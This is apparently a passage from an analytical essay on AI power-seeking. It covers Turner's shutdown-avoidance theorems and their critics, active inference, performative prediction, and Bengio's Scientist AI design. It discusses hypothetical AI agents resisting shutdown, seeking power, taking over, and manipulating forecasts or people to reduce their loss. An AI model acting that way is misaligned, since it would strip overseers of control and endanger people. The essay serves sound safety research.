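Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents usually see only part of their world. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), drops the requirement of optimality. It includes work with Prasad Tadepalli on "retargetable" decision procedures, which someone can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting, such as the reward function.

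A satisficer, for example, accepts anything good enough. Suppose it picks at random among the states whose reward meets some threshold, or among all seven if none does. Over all the shuffles of the rewards, it is equally likely to pick each state, so it still goes through door C four times in seven. So does an agent that looks for the *worst* state. The tendency arises because room C contains more of the states an agent could be aiming for, so it isn't a sign of intelligence. Intelligence matters because a less capable agent might not reach its target. Turner also proves that the tendency gets stronger as more power is at stake. With a hundred states behind door C, the off door would be best for only one goal in 103.

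Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the theorems to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that training leaves an agent with one of possibly many goals consistent with the rewards it received, and prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Suppose developers train an agent only inside room C, until it reliably prefers one of the four states. Developers learn nothing from this training about how much the agent values being off. If the rewards are still independent draws, the chance that it would rather be off is one in five, the same as before training. Developers can change this by also training the agent's response to shutdown, so the result depends on how well such training carries over to new situations.

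Turner at first drew strong conclusions from this research, predicting in his dissertation that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also thought there was about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course. He later became much more sceptical, writing in the 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on the theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward. His regret concerns whether trained systems resemble the agents in the proofs, not whether the proofs are correct. That resemblance was also the weak point in reasoning from AIXI to the systems people build.

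### How far would an agent go?

As we saw earlier, Thorstad objects to the step from the claim that something would help agents achieve their goals (goal realisation) to the claim that they will pursue it (goal pursuit). He argues that the power-seeking theorems don't establish catastrophic goal pursuit, the stronger claim that an argument for catastrophe needs.

The theorems do avoid the problem with his bank-robbery example, because a reward function represents everything the agent cares about, including any scruples, and the theorems concern the choice that is best overall. Within their toy worlds, they therefore support goal pursuit as well as goal realisation.

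The theorems are mostly about shutdown, and Thorstad calls this "premise shifting". An argument for takeover must show that an AI would try to disempower people. Resistance to shutdown helps to explain why people couldn't stop the AI, but that is a later step in the argument. On the earlier step, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents who care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

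I think the two steps are harder to separate than this suggests.

 

A household robot whose only goal is clean floors is already in conflict with its owner if it acts to stop the owner from switching it off. It has a reason to limit what the owner can do, even though it never wanted power over anyone. How far it would go depends on the drawbacks of going further, and hiding the remote control might be enough. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a nation-state that seeks power won't necessarily obliterate its competitors, because it may also care at least a little about the people who live in them.

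### Dreamland

In his next objection, Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and we put it behind door A, the world has fourteen states. Dreamland is then the best choice for eight goals in fourteen, and its POWER is 8/9. By the theorems' reasoning, most agents should go there.

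Thorstad says that defenders of the theorems can respond in two ways. They can accept the conclusion, but then developers could remove the threat by offering AI systems a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second response, but points out that it abandons the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

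The second response is better, and it can still rely on counting. If an agent values all eight Dreamland states equally, they work like a single state, and the chance that door A is best returns to one in seven. A defender can restrict the count to differences that goals are likely to be about. For an AI that wants paperclips, cures or profits, many differences in the outside world matter, but none in Dreamland do. This is a reasonable view of the goals people give to machines, but it is an assumption. The same problem arose for path entropy when the switched-off machine had a flickering memory.

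### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

Thorstad also argues that we can't predict how a particular agent will behave from facts about shuffled rewards, since an agent acts on its own values, not rearrangements of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more shuffles in which a crime has the highest value, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

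This is a strong objection to treating the proportions in the table as probabilities. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They say that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking only if we have no other information, and that we do have some, because designers try to specify good reward functions. They add that specifying one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard. On this more modest reading, the theorems show that accepting shutdown is a fairly special property that developers have to put into an agent, but they don't show that developers will fail to do so.

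Thorstad is optimistic that capable systems can learn such values. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. The answer shows that the model understood what people would object to. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do when pursuing a goal, because an AI could know what people want and still not do it, as Turner argued in his dissertation.

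### More choices without survival

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent called Sia if her desires were random. He assigns an independent random value to each complete way the world could turn out, which can include Sia's own actions. He proves that in a one-off choice between any two actions with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. If there are three or more actions and the values follow a bell curve, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance.

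A larger room is attractive only to an agent that can choose what it gets there. Suppose that behind doors B and C, wind carries the agent to a random state and keeps it there. If the states' values are independent draws from the same bell curve, the off door is now the most likely choice, at 38%, followed by door B at 33% and door C at 29%. This is because the agent can expect only the average value of the states in a room, and an average of four values is rarely very high. If the agent can steer, it gets the highest value in the room instead, and door C is again best four times in seven.

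Gallow finds that Sia does favour having more choices later. In one of his examples, she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and she knows what they are, today's is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will probably wait. He also finds that in many simple decisions she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, because keeping them lets her pick the better of two outcomes later, while new desires would commit her to one. If the three relevant values are independent draws from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

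But an agent can favour having more choices without favouring survival. Gallow imagines offering Sia a choice between a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette than with safety, so if her desires are random, she will probably play.

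Sia's safe option arguably isn't survival if Sia never makes another choice, so the three doors allow a fairer test. Suppose door C drops the agent into the off state one time in six, and otherwise works as before. Room B is safe, and an agent there can keep making choices forever. With independent, evenly spread rewards and no discounting, door C still beats door B for 58% of reward functions, compared with 67% when there was no risk. Most of these agents would therefore risk shutdown to get more options, although four in five would choose room C without the risk if that were offered too. Agents with random goals tend to favour survival when everything else is equal, but not when it means giving up enough other options.

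Gallow doubts that any of these tendencies makes human extinction likely. Getting rid of people might leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents create decisions for her to make. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow also noted that the biases he describes have opposing effects on whether Sia chooses a power-seeking plan, because there are more such plans but they tend to leave more to chance. He didn't know which effect would be stronger.

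However, Gallow's assumption that values are random and independent may understate the usefulness of resources. It makes Sia as likely to prefer a world with a thousand digits of pi as one with a million. An agent that wants digits of pi would consistently prefer worlds with more of them, which is why computers are useful to it. Gallow's result is a good reason not to predict power-seeking when we know nothing about an agent's goals, but we usually know something about the goals of a system that someone built for a purpose.

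### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney tries to keep what is right about instrumental convergence with fewer assumptions. His agents maximise expected utility over final outcomes, and the utilities of different outcomes need not be independent. He requires only that no outcome gets special treatment in advance, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. He measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome.

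If one position offers every lottery that a second does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first, because the agent can't do worse there and might do better. If the first position also lets the agent improve on the second's lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the first and will accept some risk to get there.

Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving agent can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. The three-door example is an exception, because an agent in room C can never reach the off state. If room C had an off switch, an agent that didn't discount the future would never lose by choosing door C over door A. Information also fits, since an agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power fit more loosely, since they help with many different goals. These results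 answer some of Gallow's doubts, although an agent that cares how it reaches an outcome may not regard the two positions as offering the same thing.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict all such choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent content with all but one outcome prefers the veto, which raises its chance of a satisfactory outcome from the boost's 5/6 to certainty. An agent that wants only one of the four prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. We therefore can't say which option gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing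 something about the agent's goals.

The uncertainty matters less for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. How much an agent would give up for it still depends on what the agent already has. In room C, with evenly spread rewards, the best available state has an average reward of 0.8, and access to all seven states would raise this only to 0.875. But if just one unknown state out of the seven has any reward, the same access raises the chance of success from 4/7 to certainty. An agent whose goal is satisfied by few states therefore has much more reason to risk a takeover.

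Tarsney thinks that convergence may tell us little about agents in a world like ours, where many parties hold power and seeking more of it has downsides. This limits its use for forecasting, but we can argue that there is a risk without predicting every choice. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He doesn't claim that real agents will have random goals, and he leaves open when one agent's gain in power is another's loss. If a group of friends will all accept any pizza topping someone suggests, each of them has absolute power over the order, but they can't all have that power if they want different toppings and won't give way.

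### The assumptions behind the verdict

The theorems derive power-seeking under definitions of intelligence based on reward. To conclude that most reward-maximisers avoid the off door, we have to assume that they plan far enough ahead and have enough control to use the options they keep. We also have to assume that their possible goals are spread widely over outcomes, and that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in something the goals are about. Without that last assumption, most agents would prefer Dreamland.

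The takeover threat model needs further assumptions. The agent's gain in options must come at people's expense, and it must be large enough to justify the effort and the risk of failure. The agent must also lack values that would stop it from disempowering people. Whether AI systems have such values depends on how developers train them, so we can't find out by shuffling rewards.

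## Does defining intelligence as prediction leave power-seeking out?

The power-seeking theorems are about agents that maximize reward. Definitions of intelligence as prediction leave out reward, and the simplest also leave out action, measuring only how much probability a system assigned to what then happened.

### Prediction and compression

The usual score for a prediction is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave rain a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit when it rains, and one who gave it 1/8 loses 3 bits.

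The same number measures how well a forecaster's predictions compress data. Suppose a weather station records one of four kinds of weather each day, and a forecaster gives sun a probability of 1/2, cloud 1/4, and rain and snow 1/8 each. The station can write sun as 0, cloud as 10, rain as 110 and snow as 111. The length of each code in bits equals the forecaster's loss on that kind of weather. If the forecasts are right, the record takes 1.75 bits a day on average, compared with 2 bits for a code that treats all four alike. If all four are equally common, the forecaster's code takes 2.25 bits a day on average, which is worse than the 2-bit code.

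Real probabilities are rarely such tidy fractions, but a standard technique called arithmetic coding handles them by giving the whole record a single code, at most 2 bits longer than the total log loss. Good prediction therefore guarantees good compression. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that a good compressor can also be turned into a good predictor, as long as it preserves the alphabetical order of its inputs. Without that condition, the conversion can fail. For example, a file might consist of a long, random-looking string followed by the short key that generated it. A compressor can store just the key, but a predictor reads from the beginning, so it has to guess the string before it reaches the key. If secure cryptography is possible, no efficient predictor can do that well.

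Solomonoff induction, developed by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, is the ideal behind definitions of intelligence as prediction. It averages the predictions of all possible programs, weighting them by simplicity and evidence as AIXI does. A 20-bit program starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, so the average assigns any sequence at least 2⁻²⁰ times the probability that this program assigns it. The ideal predictor's total loss can therefore exceed the program's by at most 20 bits, however long the data are. No computer can carry out the full calculation. AIXI adds rewards and a choice of actions to this predictor, and without those additions the mathematics contains no goal.

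The Hutter Prize turns the idea into a contest. Entrants compress a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia, and the size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so nobody can win by hiding the text inside the program. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested the idea more broadly with language models and found that models which compressed text better also scored higher on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) describes the relation as nearly linear.

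Qin and Zhang extend the measure from models alone to systems that use tools. They count how many bits of extra information a system needs to reproduce a target, such as a chess move or a protein sequence, and value a tool by the number of bits it saves. The rules of chess, for example, save bits by excluding illegal moves. This measure can separate two systems that both fail a hard task almost every time, because one may need far fewer bits than the other. The measure applies to systems that act, but staying switched on or gaining resources improves a system's score only if doing so saves bits on the task.

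Compression can also produce some skill without a large body of training data. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) used a tiny neural network on visual puzzles in which a solver must infer a hidden rule from a few examples. For each puzzle, their method searched for a short description of all the grids, including the missing answer. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, though large language models had already done far better. Liao and Gu also designed the network around the symmetries of these puzzles, so some of its success came from their own knowledge of the puzzles.

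Queloz and Beckmann (2026) conclude in *Why We Care About Understanding* that understanding produces compression but is not identical to it. They compare Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records to three laws, with a stenographer who copies the same records in shorthand. Both shorten the records, but only Kepler's version helps anyone understand the planets. Queloz and Beckmann also expect a system trained only for accuracy to develop models that predict well but that people can't interpret, which is a safety problem even if the system has no goals.

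### Agüera y Arcas on AI risk

Agüera y Arcas uses the prediction view to argue against fears of an AI takeover. In *Evolutionary Transition*, the last chapter of his book, which the think tank Antikythera publishes online, he says these fears would be justified if intelligence were the relentless maximisation of some quantity, but he thinks it isn't. On his account, AI became general when developers stopped training models for particular tasks and trained them to predict sequences instead.

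Agüera y Arcas also argues that living things don't maximise any single number. In an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, a car buyer starts with a basic model at $2,089 and accepts one small extra after another until the price reaches $2,593, then decides they would rather have the basic car. A buyer who always moved to a higher value could never return to the start. Agüera y Arcas compares an animal to an ant walking on a tent that dies if it touches the ground. The ant must avoid the edges but can otherwise go anywhere.

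He concludes that worrying about hostile superintelligence is more sensible than fixating on an asteroid impact but far less urgent than dealing with nuclear weapons and climate change. He is more concerned about AI-powered disinformation and surveillance, and about whether AI is compatible with capitalism.

Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, are weak evidence that defining intelligence as prediction leaves power-seeking out. Omohundro started from the same kind of preferences and predicted that a self-improving machine would remove them. Whether or not he is right about minds in general, developers can still train a system to maximise a number. Power-seeking doesn't require a maximiser either, since Turner's results also cover agents that settle for any option that is good enough.

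In the tent image, the ant's one fixed requirement is to stay alive, and Agüera y Arcas writes that "the smarter you are, the bigger the tent, and the greater your freedom." His theory of living intelligence thus combines prediction with survival and ties both to having more options. He says that AI systems have no drives of their own that they must satisfy. That may be true of a system that only predicts, but it is a claim about how people build AI and doesn't follow from the definition. He himself expects AI systems to become agents.

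### A predictor at the three doors

Suppose someone walks through one of the three doors and then moves at random, while a predictor forecasts each next state. The lowest average loss any predictor can achieve is 0 bits per step behind door A, 1 bit behind door B and 2 bits behind door C. Path entropy grew by the same amounts at each step, but higher path entropy was better, while lower loss is better here.

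A passive predictor can't do anything about the difference, because the walker goes through the same door whatever probabilities the predictor outputs. The higher loss behind door C doesn't make the predictor less intelligent, because no predictor could do better there. A fair test gives every predictor the same data and compares their losses. If the walker in room C cycled through the four states in a fixed order, a good predictor would learn the pattern and its loss would fall to zero.

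Defining intelligence as prediction leaves power-seeking out. A predictor gains nothing from being able to reach more states, and switching it off doesn't lower its score on forecasts it has already made. This conclusion depends on the predictor having no influence over its data. It can gain influence if designers let it act or if people react to its predictions.

### When action serves prediction

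The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle holds that living things keep their surprise low, both by learning about the world and by acting on it. Surprise in this sense is log loss applied to the senses. Because a creature usually can't calculate it directly, the theory uses a quantity that is never smaller:

free energy = −log₂ *p*(observation) + *D*

*p*(observation) is the probability that the creature's model gives to what it senses, and *D* measures how far its beliefs about the hidden causes are from the best beliefs it could hold. A lizard reduces *D* by working out that it feels cold because it is in the shade. To reduce the first term, it has to move into the sun, where it senses the warmth its model predicts. Researchers have built a theory of behaviour called active inference on this principle.

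The best-known objection is the dark-room problem. If creatures want to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Door A leads to such a room. An agent that chose its door to minimise log loss would pick A, the off state, because its loss there would be 0 bits per step, compared with 1 in room B and 2 in room C. Path entropy and empowerment rank the three in the opposite order. The result resembles the one for the version of AIXI with only negative rewards, since log loss is always a penalty or zero.

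Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered the objection in 2012 by arguing that a creature's observations must fit its model of itself, which is much the same constraint that Kiefer places on entropy maximisation. An animal that expects to be fed would be very surprised to find itself starving in the dark.

The door example shows what this reply adds. Active inference scores a plan partly by how much the observations it would lead to differ from those the agent expects to make. (A second term penalises ambiguous observations, but it is zero here because the agent can always see its state.) Suppose the agent expects to be off one time in a thousand and otherwise to be in each of the six room states equally often. In the last column, the agent instead expects to be off 999 times in a thousand. Lower numbers are better in every column.

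| Door | Log loss per step | Mismatch if it expects to be on | Mismatch if it expects to be off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (off) | 0 bits | 9.97 bits | 0.001 bits |
| B (two states) | 1 bit | 1.59 bits | 11.55 bits |
| C (four states) | 2 bits | 0.59 bits | 10.55 bits |

With the first expectation, the agent avoids the off state and prefers the larger room, as an empowerment-maximiser would. With the second, it switches itself off. The principle is the same in both cases, so the agent avoids the off state only because of the expectation it was given. It also prefers room C to room B only because it expects all six states equally, and would choose room B if it expected to be there.

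Evolution explains why animals expect to go on existing, since creatures that expected to be cold and hungry left few descendants. An AI system has no such history unless its designers or training provide something similar. This expectation functions much like a reward, and a later section considers whether the two are mathematically the same. Active inference can therefore be used to derive power-seeking, with the agent's expectation that it will go on existing as the main added assumption.

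### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Even a system that can't move or press buttons affects the world if people read its output. Prediction that can change the outcome is called *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as a repeating process in which developers fit a model to the world and the world then shifts in response.

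Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability *p*, the actual probability becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-fulfilling, because announcing any of them makes the real chance match it. Announcing 30% calms people slightly, and the real chance drops to about 25%. Announcing 70% alarms them, and the real chance rises to about 72%. The table gives the expected log loss for the three self-fulfilling forecasts and two others.

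| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.435 bits |
| 10% | 10% | 0.469 bits |
| 60% | 60% | 0.971 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0.469 bits |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.364 bits |

The last row has the lowest loss of any possible forecast. An AI that chose its announcement purely to minimise log loss would exaggerate the danger and almost certainly bring the bank down. It would do this because a nearly certain failure is easier to predict than an uncertain outcome, not because it wanted the bank to fail.

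Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts can't affect outcomes. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that such rules can reward manipulation when forecasts do affect outcomes. Oesterheld and his co-authors later proved that for every strictly proper rule, there is a situation where only one forecast is self-fulfilling but a different forecast scores better. They also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it lies at the edge of the range of possible forecasts.

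For yes-or-no questions, a designer can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired, but the rule must then reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast will be close to honest. Even a forecaster restricted to honest answers still prefers some of them to others. In the bank example, a forecaster scored by log loss is indifferent between 10% and 90% and avoids only the uncertain forecasts between them.

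Honesty is also a weak standard here because a forecast can be accurate without being informative. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learner can always efficiently find forecasts that match the outcomes they produce. But such forecasts can be as uninformative as possible. The 60% forecast is perfectly accurate about the bank, yet it leaves readers almost as unsure as a coin toss would. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find that the more a forecaster changes the world, the less it can learn from it. In the worst case, an app's existing users fulfil its predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the developers draw the wrong conclusions from their own data.

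### When a predictor gains from a simpler world

The bank example assumes an AI that compares announcements by the losses they would lead to, which ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce. A language model that learns to predict a fixed collection of text can't change that text, so training doesn't reward it for influence. Even with live data, the training method matters. If developers repeatedly adjust the forecast to fit the latest outcomes, without counting the forecast's effect on those outcomes, the bank forecast moves from 30% down to 10%, or from 70% up to 90%. The starting point determines which forecast the system reaches, and the system isn't steering towards either.

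*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this difference with a simple task. A learner had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable at the next step, which reduced later losses. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this effect. Learners often did exploit it under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. The selection step favoured learners that had made their later predictions easier, even though the loss function had not changed. Moving learners between copies of the environment fixed the problem in this test but worked poorly in a simulated news recommender.

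A predictor gains from a more predictable world when its output affects the events it is scored on, when the score rewards low loss without adjusting for how hard those events were to predict, and when something in the system or its training gives it credit for that effect. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways it could get this credit. The predictor might search possible outputs for the one with the best expected score. Market competition might select for predictors whose forecasts come true. A model trained only on historical data might learn to pursue low loss in general, and then be deployed where it can influence outcomes.

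Asking a predictor what would happen under each possible action, and then choosing, can fail to avoid the problem. In an example Hudson recounts, one action has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. If the predictor reports these odds honestly, the user takes the first action, and the predictor's expected loss is 1 bit. If it instead gives the first action a 20% chance, the user takes the second, so the false prediction is never tested and the expected loss falls to 0.81 bits.

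The same incentive recreates the dark-room problem in the three-door example. If a person asks a loss-minimising predictor which door to take, the predictor does best when the person chooses the off state, and it can make the other rooms sound worse than they are without being caught. A predictor that looked far enough ahead might also gain from controlling people, since they are a large source of uncertainty. Power-seeking would then follow as a means to accurate forecasts. Hudson notes that in the worst case this could threaten human survival, because people are easier to predict when they are dead.

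Hudson's remedy is to make two or more predictors compete, scoring each by how much better it does than its rivals. Making the world easier to predict helps them all equally, so none gains by doing it. Hudson proves that the user then takes the action they most prefer, if the predictors all know the true probabilities and the user follows a suitable rule for choosing. In a toy experiment, this training could also remove manipulation that a model had already learned. Real predictors will know different things, so the proof is more useful for designing the incentive than for judging how well it would work in practice.

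How strongly people respond to AI forecasts is a separate empirical question. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people a box containing $1 and a second box that, they were told, held $3 only if an AI had predicted they would leave the first one behind. The boxes were already filled, so taking both always paid a dollar more. In the first of four studies, no AI had predicted anything, yet 41% gave up the sure dollar, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In another, the supposed AI made the same prediction five times in a row, and its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% as people adapted. The rise came mainly from people whose second box was always empty, and they may have just learned to take the sure dollar. The first study is better evidence that belief in a predictor can change a choice.

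*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) argues that the danger is in letting a predictor choose among several self-fulfilling answers, since a hidden goal could guide that choice. It doesn't treat influence itself as the main problem, because people consult forecasters in order to act on what they hear. Scientist AI, a proposed non-agentic predictor, addresses the danger by having separate software choose the answer by explicit, audited criteria (*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, 2026).

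Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities that a mathematical rule fixes in advance. The system reports the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if people adopted any part of that set as their forecast. In simple cases where the set is a range, it lies between the probability without any forecast and the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasting would reach. If the bank had a 30% chance of a run when the AI stayed silent, and people reacted to ranges in a similarly regular way, the AI would report 10% to 30%. If the chance were 70%, it would report 70% to 90%. That report could still start a run, even though the AI had not chosen it.

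## Can a very capable predictor be trained without becoming an agent?

A system that only predicts has no use for power unless something rewards it for influencing events. The main attempt to build a very capable predictor that is never rewarded this way is Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is meant to be highly intelligent by the prediction definition and to have no goals. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal research organisation, in June 2025 to develop it. Philanthropists contributed $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

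### Three pillars of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has almost none, however intelligent they are. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess program does if it prefers winning to losing. On this account, a classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities is not goal-directed, but it becomes so if its designers give one class twice the weight of another.

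The Scientist AI proposal is based on the claim that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most risks of that kind. The design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and limits the affordances to reporting probabilities. It restricts both goals and affordances because agency comes in degrees and a single safeguard might fail.

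A predictor that isn't an agent plausibly wouldn't try to take over, because that requires a goal and some way to act on it. It could still contribute to other harms. A forecast can start a bank run even if the forecaster has no goals, and a person with bad intentions can use a predictor by supplying both the goal and the actions.

Bengio and colleagues consider an ordinary language model, trained only to match human text, not goal-directed in their sense, but its output can still reflect the goals of the people who wrote that text. If the story so far is about a machine that faces shutdown, the most likely continuation may have the machine resist, and software connected to the model could turn those words into actions. Scientist AI should be able to predict what such a character would do without answering as that character.

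### What people said and what is so

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio and a larger team published in 2026, develops the design into a formal argument. The first step is to relabel each training record as either a factual observation, such as a measurement or a proof, or a "communication act", which records who said something, where and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims in its list of questions and answers that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The training data records only that the society stated this in 2025. The system, which the team calls the Predictor, has to assign a separate probability to the claim itself.

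Users can then ask whether a drug is safe and get a different answer than if they had asked what its manufacturer says. Most of the data will be communication acts, though, so the Predictor needs a way to learn about the facts behind them. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could account for each record. When the record is a claim, the proposals must include the claim itself. "The drug is safe" might explain why doctors in several countries reported good results, while "the company wanted to sell it" might better explain an advertisement.

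The team expects facts to be central to the best explanations, because one fact can account for what many people say in many places. They present this as an assumption that developers should test. The assumption seems most reliable where measurements are plentiful, and less reliable where nearly everyone repeats the same untested belief.

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after assigning initial weights to hypotheses and updating them on the data. The hypotheses are causal models of the world, and simpler ones start with more weight. The target is therefore closely related to Solomonoff induction and depends in the same way on the choice of description language.

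When the Predictor's target is a posterior, each question has one correct answer, so the Predictor has no room to choose an answer based on its effects. Questions that assume something impossible are an exception. The probability of *Y* given *X* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *X*. If *X* has probability zero, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer fits. Bengio and colleagues would have the system reject such questions and any that assume something extremely improbable.

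The team calls a Predictor honest if it approximates this posterior. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor or the initial weights are bad.

### Training that ignores consequences

The second requirement is "consequence-invariant" training. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of records, and nothing that happens after they deploy it may affect the training objective, the updates or the choice between saved versions.

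Suppose the developers have records of 900 people who each walked through one of the three doors, 300 per door, and then made one random move. The lowest total loss a predictor can expect on these records is 300 × 0 + 300 × 1 + 300 × 2 = 900 bits. What the Predictor later tells people can't change that figure, and learning to describe room C falsely would only increase its loss on the records.

Now suppose the developers release two versions to the public and keep the one with the lower average loss. The first version's users spread evenly across the doors, so its loss is 1 bit per move. The second frightens everyone into the off state, so its loss is zero. Keeping the second version would reward manipulation, as population-based training did in the experiment by Krueger and colleagues. The team's rule forbids choosing versions this way.

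The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. To do this, it treats an answer as an event that someone outside the system sets, and estimates what would follow if the system announced, for example, 30%.

The team also tries to define mathematically what it means to have no preference about the future. Roughly, if two futures are interchangeable given the past and the initial weights, swapping them should make no difference to the training. They illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If the Predictor's forecast probability of an increase is between ¼ and ¾, it becomes the true probability, so the Predictor could steer the number through its forecasts.

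In this world, up and down are mirror images. A Predictor that treats them alike can't drive the number to +10 from both sides, because it would have to favour +10 over −10. But it can drive the number back towards zero, since swapping up and down leaves that pattern unchanged. The team acknowledges this gap, which matters because announcing ¼ or ¾ instead of ½ also cuts the expected loss from 1 bit to 0.81 bits per step. A predictor can therefore pass the mirror test and still make its world easier to predict, and only the ban on feedback from deployment removes its incentive to make the world more predictable.

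Under that ban, the team says, the results of deployment must not shape the selection of future Predictors either. A company would arguably break the ban if it dropped one version because customers disliked its forecasts and kept another because it sold well. Following the ban for years in a competitive market would be much harder than following it in one training run.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

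Real training never reaches the ideal posterior exactly, so the team also has to show that the remaining errors are unlikely to be dangerous. Their system includes a guardrail that uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified. If the increase is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it, even with this guardrail, would multiply the odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers.

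The main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

All possible Predictors can be sorted into groups with about the same training loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins. *C* is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends almost entirely on the reasons for thinking *R* and *C* are small.

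The case for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many errors in the same direction. The team imagines a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, which gradually makes 100 healthy users severely ill. The Predictor would have to approve about 100 harmful replies per user, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The case for a small *C* is that nothing in the training signal selects for dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only by accident.

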